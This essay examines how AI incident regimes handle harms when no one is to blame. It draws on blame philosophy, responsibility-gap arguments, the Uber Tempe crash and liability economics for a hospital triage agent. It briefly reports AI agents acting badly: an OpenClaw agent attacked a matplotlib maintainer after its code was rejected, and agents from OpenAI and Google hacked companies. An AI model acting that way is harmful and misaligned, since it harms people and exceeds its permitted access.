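# What AI Incident Regimes Can Do When No One Is to Blame

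## What does blame do after something goes wrong?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes or nearly causes harm. An AI incident regime is the set of rules and institutions that determine who must report the event, who investigates it, who pays the injured person and who, if anyone, faces a penalty. Lawmakers have borrowed many of these rules from medicine, aviation and road traffic, where people have long wanted to know whose fault an accident was.

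After an AI failure, there may be no one to blame, because several careful people can each contribute a little to a harm that none of them could have foreseen. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. It is a practical problem as well as a legal one, because blame discourages carelessness, helps injured people get compensation, pushes organisations to find out what happened, and puts on record that someone suffered a wrong. When nobody deserves blame, something else has to serve these purposes.

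Blame can be angry or dispassionate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives a paradigm case in which a person is wronged and responds with resentment and a rebuke. In *What's the Point of Blame?* (2016), the philosopher Miranda Fricker imagines two friends who hear on the news that French lorry drivers may strike. One blames the union leaders, the other blames the management, and neither feels much about it. For Fricker, angry and dispassionate blame share at least a judgement that someone is at fault.

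### Cause, culpability, liability and accountability

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The case helps separate four ideas that people mix up in ordinary talk.

The driver is causally responsible, meaning only that his actions were among the causes of the harm, but he is not culpable. Culpability means being at fault in a way that deserves blame, through intention, recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) or negligence (failing to take reasonable care). For Fricker, it depends on whether others could reasonably have expected the person to act differently, know the relevant facts and understand why the act was wrong. The careful driver did everything that could reasonably be expected of him, and Fricker concludes, "If no fault, then no appropriate blame."

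The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Why Blame?*, offers a more exact test, under which people are blameworthy for an action if they failed to do what some reason called for and had neither a justification nor an excuse. A reasonable mistake counts as an excuse, which would cover a professional who sensibly trusts software that turns out to be wrong. Gardner also counts lack of skill among the faults that an action can reveal, so good intentions on all sides don't guarantee that nobody is to blame. A wall that falls down may reflect badly on a builder who meant well and worked hard.

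Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty, and it does not always depend on culpability. Under a negligence rule, the child's family must show that the driver was careless. Under strict liability, the driver, or more likely his insurer, pays for the harm even if no one proves he was careless. Legal systems accept strict liability much more readily when a person faces having to pay than when he faces prison. *The Expressive Theory*, a set of Pomona College course notes on the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, gives his explanation, which is that imprisonment condemns a person, while a fine need not.

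That leaves accountability, which Mark Bovens (2007) defines in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The lorry driver is accountable when he explains himself to the police, even if they do not penalise him. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and he points out that many such arrangements do not focus on finding fault. Ombudsmen in many countries, for example, cannot impose sanctions but can still be very effective in securing redress. On his definition, publishing information does not amount to accountability unless a particular body can question the people who publish it. A public list of AI failures would therefore fall short if nobody could question the companies on it.

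### The four functions

Deterrence means giving people or companies a reason, in advance, to prevent harm. A haulage firm that expects to pay for every crash has a reason to replace worn brakes early. The classic source is the English philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, he held that all punishment is in itself an evil, and that the state should use it only to prevent a greater one. He said the state should not punish in four cases: where there was no harm, where punishment could not prevent the harm, where it would do more harm than it prevented, and where the harm would stop without it. None of these cases depends on what the offender deserves. Igor Primoratz recounts in *Punishment as Language* (1989) that Bentham thought it would be folly or cruelty to hang a man if hanging an effigy would frighten the public equally well. Scholars of law and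 economics, Guido Calabresi among the first, later applied this reasoning to accidents. They treat liability as a price on causing harm and look for the rule that minimizes the total cost of accidents and precautions.

Redress is what a victim receives to repair a harm, chiefly money and care. For example, a plumber who floods a flat pays for the new floor. Theorists of corrective justice, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, try to explain why the plumber in particular should pay. Jules Coleman grounds the duty in responsibility for a wrongful loss. Ernest Weinrib grounds it in the relationship between the two parties. Because one did the injustice that the other suffered, the wrongdoer must repair it for the victim. The difference matters when the state pays instead. The state's money may buy an identical floor, but on Weinrib's view the payment belongs to distributive justice, the sharing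 of burdens across a society, and does not correct the injustice between the plumber and the householder.

Institutional learning means finding out why a harm happened and changing practice so that it does not recur. For example, if a pharmacist hands out the wrong tablets because two boxes look alike, the pharmacy can move one of them to another shelf. Bovens names learning as one of three perspectives for judging an accountability arrangement, alongside a democratic and a constitutional one. Accountability can help an organisation learn because the organisation must find out what it did before it can explain itself. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen's description of accountability, in which establishing the facts and assigning causality come before anyone applies a standard or a sanction.

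Blame also serves as moral expression, the public statement that what happened was wrong and that the victim did not deserve it. In *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson (1962) gives the example of someone treading on your hand. The pain may be the same whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but in the second case you will feel a resentment that you would not feel in the first. Strawson explains that people demand some degree of goodwill from one another and resent its absence. Pleas such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed" remove the resentment because they show that the injury was compatible with goodwill. The person excused is still someone from whom others can demand goodwill, unlike a child or a madman.

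Laboratory evidence suggests that Strawson conceded too much in allowing that an accidental injury may hurt as much as a deliberate one. *The Sting of Intentional Pain* (Gray and Wegner, 2008) reports that volunteers who believed another person was giving them electric shocks on purpose rated the shocks as more painful than those who thought the same shocks were accidental. Volunteers also seemed to get used to the accidental shocks but not to the deliberate ones, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Pain is more intense when inflicted on purpose* (2008). A laboratory shock is far less serious than a ruined life, but the result supports the idea that a perceived insult is part of the injury. It also gives some reason to expect that victims who believe nobody was at fault have less to resent, though many will not believe this until someone has shown them.

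In a 1965 paper, Feinberg extended the idea from private feelings to public institutions. He argued that punishment differs from a mere penalty because it expresses condemnation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* lists parking tickets and demotions among his examples of penalties that do not condemn. Primoratz sets out four things that condemnation achieves on Feinberg's account. When the state convicts a surgeon of operating while drunk, for example, it disowns the act, refuses to go along with it, shows that it takes the law against such acts seriously, and clears the nurses and the anaesthetist, who might otherwise remain under suspicion.

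Fricker's account is about blame that one person expresses to another. Suppose your neighbours promised to walk your dog but neglected him all weekend, and you tell them so, with feeling. Fricker calls this Communicative Blame. Its purpose is to produce remorse, by which she means a pained understanding of the wrong one has done. If it works, the neighbours come to see the weekend more as you do. It can work even on people who saw no reason to act differently, as long as they care about your respect, because treating them as if they had recognised the reason can lead them to recognise it. The neighbours may also persuade you that you are making too much of it, which brings your views closer too. Blame that never reaches the wrongdoer keeps some of this purpose, as when friends arguing about a French strike test their moral views on each other.

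### Which of these jobs belong to blame?

Redress and institutional learning are functions of accountability as a whole. An insurer can pay for the floor, and an inspector can ask about the tablets, without blaming anyone. Blame often starts the process, as when an angry family writes to the hospital or a reporter asks for a name. It can also spoil the resulting inquiry. Erin Kelly (2020), in *The Retributive Sentiments*, criticises Strawson and other leading writers on blame for considering the quality of a wrongdoer's will largely apart from psychological or social context. An investigator who wants to prevent the next accident needs that context, including the staffing, the screen layout and the instructions.

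Deterrence is more closely tied to blame, though a price on harm can deter without it. Fricker observes that the prospect of other people's reproaches helps keep behaviour in check. Primoratz makes a similar point in discussing the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen. Six months in jail deters a thief. If an illness that brought the same confinement and loss of money would deter him less, then some of the deterrence comes from the disgrace of jail.

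Of blame's functions, expressing moral judgement is the most closely tied to blame itself, because it is hard to say what blaming someone would be if it expressed no judgement that they had done wrong.

Thinking about blame in terms of its uses is dangerous because it can seem to justify blaming innocent people. If the aim is to frighten the careless or satisfy the public, blaming an innocent person works as long as the public believes that person is guilty. Primoratz raises this objection against deterrence and against several theories that treat punishment as expression. Strawson had already made the underlying complaint that blame's usefulness in regulating behaviour is not even the right sort of basis for it. Usefulness explains why a society might miss blame, but it does not justify blaming a nurse who did nothing wrong.

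### The case against blame, and Gardner's reply

Some philosophers think we would do better without blame. The Stoic Epictetus taught that the uneducated blame others, beginners blame themselves, and the wise blame nobody. Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard offer a modern version of this view that draws on clinical practice. They would hold people responsible for harmful conduct without anger, contempt or other hostile feelings, because such feelings tend to get in the way of better behaviour. The legal scholar Barbara Fried objects to blame itself because she thinks it condemns people for what they could not help doing. George Sher replied to her in the *Boston Review* that a commitment to morality requires blame.

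Gardner was himself a blame sceptic for many years, and he thinks the sceptics' best argument is that blame is superfluous. The careful lorry driver is not blameworthy, but what he did still leaves him with feelings he cannot shake off and perhaps debts he can never repay. Sceptics ask what blame would add if responsibility alone does this much.

Gardner's answer begins with character. People are dishonest, or bad builders, only through doing things that show it, and to say that an action shows it is to say that the action reflects badly on the person, which is a judgement of blameworthiness. To give up such judgements, we would have to stop judging people's character and skill altogether, in friendship and politics as much as in court, and Gardner doubts that human beings could. He thinks blame is simply the attitude that fits a blameworthy person, as trust fits a trustworthy one. He still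 concedes a good deal to Lacey and Pickard. Voicing blame to the person's face, which he calls reproach, is an action, so it is fair to ask whether it does any good. Often it does not, and he sees no case for the harshness that usually comes with it.

The reply seems right, but it defends only a judgement and leaves open whether any institution should act on it. It also applies only where somebody's conduct reflects badly on them. Gardner and the sceptics agree that no one is to blame when everyone took proper care.

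### A hospital case

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI triage agent, a program that reads each new patient's notes and vital signs and ranks waiting patients by urgency. One night the agent ranks a patient too low. Treatment starts hours late, and the delay causes a permanent injury. No one involved was careless or incompetent. The engineers had tested the agent properly. The managers had checked it before they bought it and had monitored it since. The clinician on duty followed a sound protocol and had no sign that this ranking was wrong.

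The agent's ranking is among the causes of the injury, but nobody is culpable. Whether anyone could sensibly blame the agent itself is a separate question. Liability depends on local law. The patient would probably get no compensation under a negligence rule, while the hospital or the developer would have to pay under strict liability. The hospital and the developer may still be accountable either way, since a regulator can demand an explanation from people who did nothing wrong.

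Redress here means money and care, possibly for life, that the patient can get without having to prove a fault that never existed. A no-fault fund pays victims who prove a covered injury, whether or not anyone was to blame.

For institutional learning, someone has to work out why the agent misjudged this patient and whether it is misjudging similar patients at the other hospitals that use it. A single emergency department can hardly answer the second question from one incident. Mandatory incident reporting requires the hospital or the developer to notify an authority of such harms and, in some schemes, of near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. A blameless postmortem is a written review that looks for causes in the system and does not punish the people involved.

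Deterrence is harder to provide when no one is to blame. Bentham opposed punishment where it cannot prevent the harm, and a penalty for carelessness could not have prevented an incident in which nobody was careless. But the hospital and the developer could still have paid for more testing, added a second human check, or kept the agent out of the emergency department for another year. To get them to weigh those options, a regime has to cover decisions that no court would call negligent.

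The hospital also has to decide what to say to the patient. By Strawson's standard, everyone involved may have shown all the regard the patient could demand, and the kind of blame Fricker describes, which is meant to bring a wrongdoer to remorse, would then have no target. Without someone else's conviction to clear them, the clinician may work under suspicion for years unless an inquiry establishes that the suspicion is unfounded. Williams's driver might write to the child's parents or send flowers to the ward. Gardner reads such gestures as showing that the accident did not come from indifference. The hospital's director could visit the patient in the same spirit, but the director, unlike the driver, did not personally cause the injury.

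## When does an AI failure have no culpable person?

The hospital case is defined so that everyone took proper care, but in a real incident someone may not have. When people say no one is to blame, they may mean that nobody was at fault, that many people were each slightly at fault, that somebody was at fault but no one can prove it, or that somebody was at fault but no law covers what they did. These situations call for different remedies.

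Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes an accident that was nobody's fault. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. Matthias observes that society blames no one for such accidents and spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. A no-fault fund would spread the cost of a patient's injury in the same way. Searching harder for a culprit would waste time or lead to blaming someone who was not at fault.

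Many people were at fault when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), recounts that an assistant boatman went to sleep and left the doors open, that nobody checked them, and that the designers also made mistakes. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Several people were responsible, and it is hard to work out how much each contributed. Treating the disaster as faultless would excuse their carelessness. Courts have a better tool in joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover full damages from any one wrongdoer and leaves the wrongdoers to divide the cost among themselves.

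The same chapter describes stepping in chewing gum. Someone dropped it and deserves a reprimand, but that person is long gone. The AI equivalent might be a developer that skipped a safety test and kept no records. The victim then needs evidence, so the remedy is a duty to keep and disclose logs, or a rule that a company without records must prove that it took care.

Sometimes everyone knows who was careless, but no law makes that carelessness an offence or a ground for compensation. Better logs would not help, and legislators would have to change the law.

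A no-fault fund is appealing in large part because it could pay the patient in all of these situations. The danger is that once the patient has been paid, nobody will try to find out which situation occurred.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias expected learning machines to make accidents without a culprit much more common. He starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

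Learning machines make it harder to assign blame. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and fix the errors in it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. A system that keeps learning in use must also make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator chose it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be blamed fairly. He doubts that society will give them up. Experts cannot supervise them all, because many are built for places where no expert is available or for work too fast for a human to follow.

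In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom a court should try. The programmers are not at fault unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they did not foresee. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Sparrow also rules out the machine, since he thinks nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control but too immature to answer for what they do. Because he holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

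Matthias and Sparrow disagree about whether unpredictability alone removes responsibility. Matthias thinks people lose responsibility when they can no longer predict the machine. Sparrow points out that an artillery officer cannot predict where every shell will land and is still responsible for firing. Sparrow thinks the officer escapes responsibility only when the weapon really chooses its own targets, though he admits that what this choice involves remains somewhat mysterious. If Sparrow is right, being unpredictable is not enough for Matthias's lift or a triage agent to create a responsibility gap.

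Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps in 2021. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) lists them as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The hospital has a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame for the late treatment. It has a moral accountability gap if the clinician cannot explain the ranking to the patient, and a public accountability gap if the managers cannot explain it to a regulator. It has an active responsibility gap if staff did not know, before the accident, what they were supposed to do to prevent harm. The hospital could train its staff, keep good records and explain the ranking fully, and still have nobody to blame.

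### Is the decision to deploy enough?

Critics reply that somebody chose to switch the machine on. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares the user to a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, then has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The chapter holds the driver responsible, despite the loss of control, for knowingly taking the risk, and it holds a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon responsible for the same reason. Johannes Himmelreich also disputes the premise about control, arguing that commanders do control whether such weapons inflict harm. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He argues that responsibility takes several forms, and that people can still demand an explanation or a correction where blame is inappropriate. Peter Königs doubts that the gaps matter much even if they exist.

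The critics are right that negligence does not require anyone to foresee the particular accident. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open is negligent even without knowing whom the tiger will bite. So Matthias is wrong to dismiss statistical knowledge on the ground that knowing how 97% of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors.

The epilepsy example proves less than the chapter claims, though. The driver seems culpable because we assume that driving was an unreasonable risk. If the driver had gone years without a seizure, was taking medication and had a doctor's permission to drive, most people would call the accident bad luck, even though the driver knew one was possible. The chapter says that people who take a risk are responsible for it and may face punishment if it turns out badly. By that standard, every surgeon who loses a patient in a well-judged operation would be culpable.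 A hospital that chooses to use a triage agent is answerable for that choice, but its culpability depends on whether the benefits justified the risk and whether it passed up a safer way of getting them.

This leaves two kinds of failure with no culpable person. Some harms are of a kind nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and the chapter concedes that there may be a gap here. Others are foreseeable but come from worthwhile risks that people took carefully. AI may produce more of both, but neither is new. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, likewise accepts that responsibility gaps arise with AI but denies that they are unique to it.

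Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* suggests that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous military robot does. A hospital director could similarly promise to explain the agent's failures or resign over them. This would make the director accountable, and perhaps liable, but not culpable, because promising to answer for a failure doesn't mean the director was careless.

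### When the company is at fault

In his 2004 paper, Matthias treats the manufacturer and the programmer as much the same. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. This raises the possibility that a company is culpable when none of its employees is.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can itself be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake, and has control over what it does. Part of their case rests on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a triage agent, and the company's rule is to release it only if the tests were adequate and hospital staff could catch its errors. Ana accepts the tests but doubts the staff. Ben trusts the staff but not the tests. Carla is satisfied on both points.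 If the directors vote on the release itself, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the company releases the agent, although only Carla thinks it should. A company can therefore act on a judgement that most of its decision-makers reject.

That alone does not make the company culpable. But suppose three hospitals each report one strange ranking, and three support teams each record a one-off problem, as their instructions require. Together, the reports would have revealed a dangerous pattern. No employee saw more than one report, but the company had all three and could have compared them, as a careful developer of medical software would have done. The manager who designed the reporting process is sometimes to blame, but that manager may have left years ago, after designing a process that was sensible for a company with two customers.

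The official inquiry into the Zeebrugge ferry disaster found carelessness at every level of the ferry company, but a manslaughter prosecution of the company collapsed in 1990 because English law required a senior individual who was personally guilty. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a court can now convict an organisation for a gross failure in how it managed its activities.

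An investigator who finds no culpable employee therefore still has to check whether the company is at fault. A regime that treated every failure without a culpable employee as blameless would excuse the developer that never compared its reports. In the original hospital case, there is still no one to blame, because the developer and the hospital had sound procedures as well as careful staff.

### Can anyone answer for an autonomous agent?

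Two papers from 2026 argue that accountability for some AI systems is impossible. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 academic papers and on 27 interviews that the researchers had conducted with AI professionals for a broader project. Thirteen interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven legal and seven sociotechnical. The researchers coded the material into 20 conditions under which accountability fails and wrote a diagnostic question for each.

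A study based on 15 papers and a set of interviews divides the problem of many hands by where responsibility is spread thin: inside one organisation, along a supply chain, or in a chain of AI agents that start further agents. It adds the case of companies powerful enough to set their own rules. It also describes how accountability shifts away from the people who should bear it. Companies push it onto others through disclaimers and terms of service. People who defer to software stop using their own moral judgement, and people who think of software as human-like may blame the software. Some organisations name a responsible person who has no authority to intervene. The interviews also showed that some practitioners did not know about the accountability standards that applied to them, a simpler problem that the 15 papers did not mention.

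The researchers then applied their questions to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library, after the project rejected code the agent had submitted. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The researchers detected 17 of their 20 conditions, but they acknowledge that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may partly explain the high count.

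The case does not fit the paper's title very well. Someone had deployed the agent and could have prevented the attack, so there was a person to question, but nobody knew who it was. A register of agents and their operators would have helped. Nguyen and colleagues consider software's inability to experience punishment or remorse impossible to remedy, but this rules out accountability only if the software itself has to answer.

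Tibebu and Shemtaga offer a mathematical proof. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a quantity to divide among the people and AI agents involved, and set four axioms for dividing it:

- **Attributability:** an agent receives a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** an agent's share cannot exceed the probability it could assign to the outcome, given its action and what it knew.
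- **Non-vacuity:** at least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops in which people and AI agents respond to one another. The smallest such loop has *n* members. Each AI agent in these loops has an autonomy score from 0 to 1, which is how much of its behaviour falls outside what its human supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. *Λ* is the lowest of these scores. Under some further assumptions, no member of the smallest loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *Λ*. Nobody outside the loop affects these outcomes, so only its *n* members can receive shares of responsibility, and these total at most *n*(1 − *Λ*). Completeness requires the shares to total 1, which is impossible whenever *Λ* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, even without non-vacuity.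 For example, if the smallest loop has three members and *Λ* is 0.7, the shares total at most 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one.

The theorem does not show that any system in use has crossed this threshold. In the paper's worked examples, a clinical system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, both under the threshold of 0.667 for a loop of three. A system for elected officials has no such loop. The paper also reports simulations on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which it describes as a check on the model's internal consistency.

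The axioms are also open to doubt. Foreseeability caps responsibility at the chance of harm, but a man who plays Russian roulette with someone else's head has a one-in-six chance of killing, and he is wholly to blame if the gun fires. Completeness requires somebody to be responsible for every outcome, which rules out the Mars technician's accident by definition. The axioms also allow software to hold a share of responsibility. Two of the three members of the clinical loop are AI agents, so a system that satisfies every axiom might still have no culpable human. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. List and Pettit's view of organisations points in that direction.

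*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes replacing the inquiry into causation with strict liability or no-fault schemes where nobody can separate the human contribution from the AI's. This makes sense for compensation, but it gives no reason to assume that everyone was careful. A person can be plainly reckless even when nobody can measure how much the recklessness contributed.

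### Blaming the nearest human

People can also find a culprit too quickly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

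On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and had cut the crew from two operators to one. The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020,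 pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was at fault. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and the board criticised Uber for doing too little about this. Many people contributed to the failure, but the criminal law dealt only with Vasquez's share of it.

Arguments that trace responsibility to the user run the same risk. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious culprit, because the occupant knows that such cars can crash. But the manufacturer knows far more about the danger and can do far more to reduce it. The hospital's clinician is in a similar position to the occupant. If the clinician has half a minute per patient and no way to check the agent, a rule that a clinician must approve every ranking does little to protect patients, and its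 main effect is to settle in advance who will take the blame.

### Intrusions without an offender

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, someone can be at fault without committing an offence. Fischer and Presta explain in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that prosecutors must prove the attacker meant to get into a computer without permission, or to go beyond the permission they had. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test. Fischer and Presta conclude that there is no clear responsible party when AI systems act by themselves.

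The offence requires intent, which makes it hard to convict anyone for the agent's intrusion. The agent may have sought access deliberately, in some sense, but a court cannot convict software. A court could convict the engineers who started the agent, but only if they intended the intrusion. Prosecutors cannot combine the agent's purpose with the engineers' legal personhood to make a single offender. This problem does not arise if an engineer tells an agent to break into a competitor's server, because the engineer intends the access and the agent is a tool.

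Parts of the Act cover people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally accessed the computer without authorization. An engineer who ignores repeated warnings that a hacking test has a live internet connection may therefore be culpable by ordinary standards without having committed this offence.

Whether Congress should change the law depends on what the company did. If the company took every reasonable precaution, nobody was at fault, and a new crime would not change that. If it ignored warnings, there is a culprit, but the present Act does not cover them. Congress could make it an offence to run such agents recklessly, or make companies pay for the damage whether or not they were careless. Under either law, a court could decide the case without asking what the agent intended.

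## Can companies be deterred without proof of fault?

A company can respond to a cost without having done anything wrong. Airlines, for example, buy more efficient aircraft when fuel becomes expensive. Liability can deter in the same way if the company can foresee the cost, can reduce it, and expects to pay it. The developer of the triage agent and the hospital that uses it could meet these conditions even if all their employees were careful.

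Some charges give developers no reason to prevent harm, though. A fund that pays every injured patient could make developers more or less careful than negligence law does, depending on how it calculates what each developer owes.

### A worked example

The standard comparison of negligence and strict liability comes from the economist Steven Shavell. In his model, a company spends *x* on care, which determines the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that either rule can lead a company to choose this level. Under strict liability, the company pays for both the care and the harm, so it is in its own interest to minimise their sum. Under negligence, the company avoids liability by taking the care that the court requires, so it chooses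 the best level if the court has set the standard there.

Suppose the triage agent has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 million of harm. A second check on its rankings would cost the developer $40,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $200,000 a year to $100,000, so the check is worth buying. Whether the developer buys it depends on who pays for accidents.

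Under negligence, a developer without the check expects to pay $200,000 a year in damages. With the check, it spends $40,000 on it and owes nothing for accidents that still happen. Under strict liability, it pays for accidents either way, so the check costs $40,000 and saves $100,000 in expected damages.

Suppose lawmakers replace liability with a no-fault fund, and 100 similar developers share its costs equally. If none of them has the check, there are two accidents a year on average, and the fund charges each developer $200,000 a year. A developer that buys the check saves the fund $100,000 a year, but its own levy falls by only $1,000. No developer has a reason to buy the check alone, although each would be $60,000 a year better off if they all bought it.

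The fund could instead charge a higher levy to developers with worse accident records. Suppose each developer eventually pays half the cost of its own accidents through higher levies, and all 100 developers share the other half. The check then saves a developer $50,500 in levies, which is enough to justify buying it.

| Rule | Yearly cost without the check | Yearly cost with the check | Gain from buying it |
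|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Strict liability | $200,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Flat levy on 100 firms | $200,000 | $239,000 | −$39,000 |
| Levy based half on own record | $200,000 | $189,500 | $10,500 |

With these figures, the levy works once a developer bears about 40% of its own accident costs. This is hard to arrange. Serious accidents are so rare that about 82% of developers without the check would go ten years without one, compared with about 90% of those with it, so the fund can infer very little from a clean record about whether a developer has the check. After an accident, the fund would have to collect about $4 million extra from the developer, which might close down before paying.

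A fund could also charge developers less if they take precautions it can verify. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, makes this point about insurers. An insurer can easily confirm that a company has installed a safety device and reduce its premium. It is much harder to tell how well a nuclear plant trains its operators, and a plant with full insurance has less reason to train them well. A fund could probably confirm that the second check exists, but would have more trouble judging whether the people doing it pay attention.

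### Where negligence and strict liability differ

Negligence gives the developer a larger gain from buying the check, but patients bear the $100,000 of expected harm that remains, so the developer has no reason to count that harm when deciding how widely to sell the agent. Suppose the agent is worth $120,000 a year and the developer earns all of it. Under negligence, the developer pays $40,000 for the check, makes $80,000 and keeps selling, even though the check and the remaining accidents together cost $20,000 more than the agent is worth. Under strict liability, the developer would lose that $20,000 itself and withdraw the agent.

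*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes the level of care from the level of activity. If careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they still injure, for example, fares leave out the cost of those injuries and people take too many taxis. Strict liability raises fares to include that cost, so people take fewer. A negligence rule gives companies no reason to reduce the injuries that remain when everyone takes proper care, because no one is at fault for them.

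Customers could put some pressure on companies to make safer products if they knew how dangerous each product was. In Shavell's example, diners who know only the average risk of food poisoning cannot tell which restaurants are clean, so a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals. Hospitals choosing between triage agents are in a similar position unless someone publishes each agent's failures, and patients usually don't choose the agent.

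Negligence also requires a court to determine what the company should have done and what it did, whereas under strict liability the court only has to establish that the company caused the harm and how large the harm was. Shavell observes that courts can hardly check how often a driver looked in the rear-view mirror, so a negligence rule does little to encourage it. Much of a developer's care is equally hard to check, such as how persistently its engineers looked for rare failures before ending testing. Under strict liability, the developer benefits from that work even if no court learns of it.

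Companies have less reason to take care if victims do not sue. A patient may never find out that software put him at the back of the queue. If only one victim in four recovers damages, the check saves a strictly liable developer $25,000, which is less than the check costs. Shavell proposes multiplying damages, in this example by four, to make up for the victims who recover nothing. This is one economic argument for punitive damages.

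Negligence would still work if the developer had the same one-in-four chance of paying, because going without the check would cost it $50,000 a year. But the chance would probably be lower, because a patient would have to prove that someone built the neural network carelessly, not only that it injured him. If one victim in ten wins under negligence and one in two wins under strict liability, only strict liability gives the developer enough reason to buy the check.

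A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes is "judgment proof", and negligence can deter such companies better than strict liability. A developer with $3 million in assets will treat a $10 million accident as a $3 million one, since it cannot lose more than it has. If a $40,000 check would cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, then under strict liability it saves the developer only 1% of $3 million, or $30,000, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, a developer that runs the check isn't liable, so the check saves it the full 2% of $3 million, or $60,000, and it runs the check. With these figures, negligence deters any developer with more than $2 million in assets, while strict liability deters only those with more than $4 million.

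Strict liability also deters less when several companies share the damages. If the developer, the hospital and a software supplier each pay a third of every claim, the developer saves only about $33,000 by adding the check. That is less than the check costs, so the developer has no financial reason to add it. Under negligence, a company that is careless when the others are careful is liable for all the damages. The three companies could solve the problem by splitting the cost of the check, but they would have to know about the risk and agree to the split in advance.

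Neither rule is better in general. Strict liability suits a solvent company whose precautions are hard to observe and whose product does harm even when everyone is careful. A large AI developer fits that description fairly well, at least for accidents whose damages it can pay.

### What happened when lawmakers removed fault

Car insurance provides the best-studied test. Under no-fault insurance, injured drivers claim from their own insurers and can sue the other driver only if their losses or injuries pass a threshold. Massachusetts adopted it in 1971, and by 1975 sixteen American states had done so.

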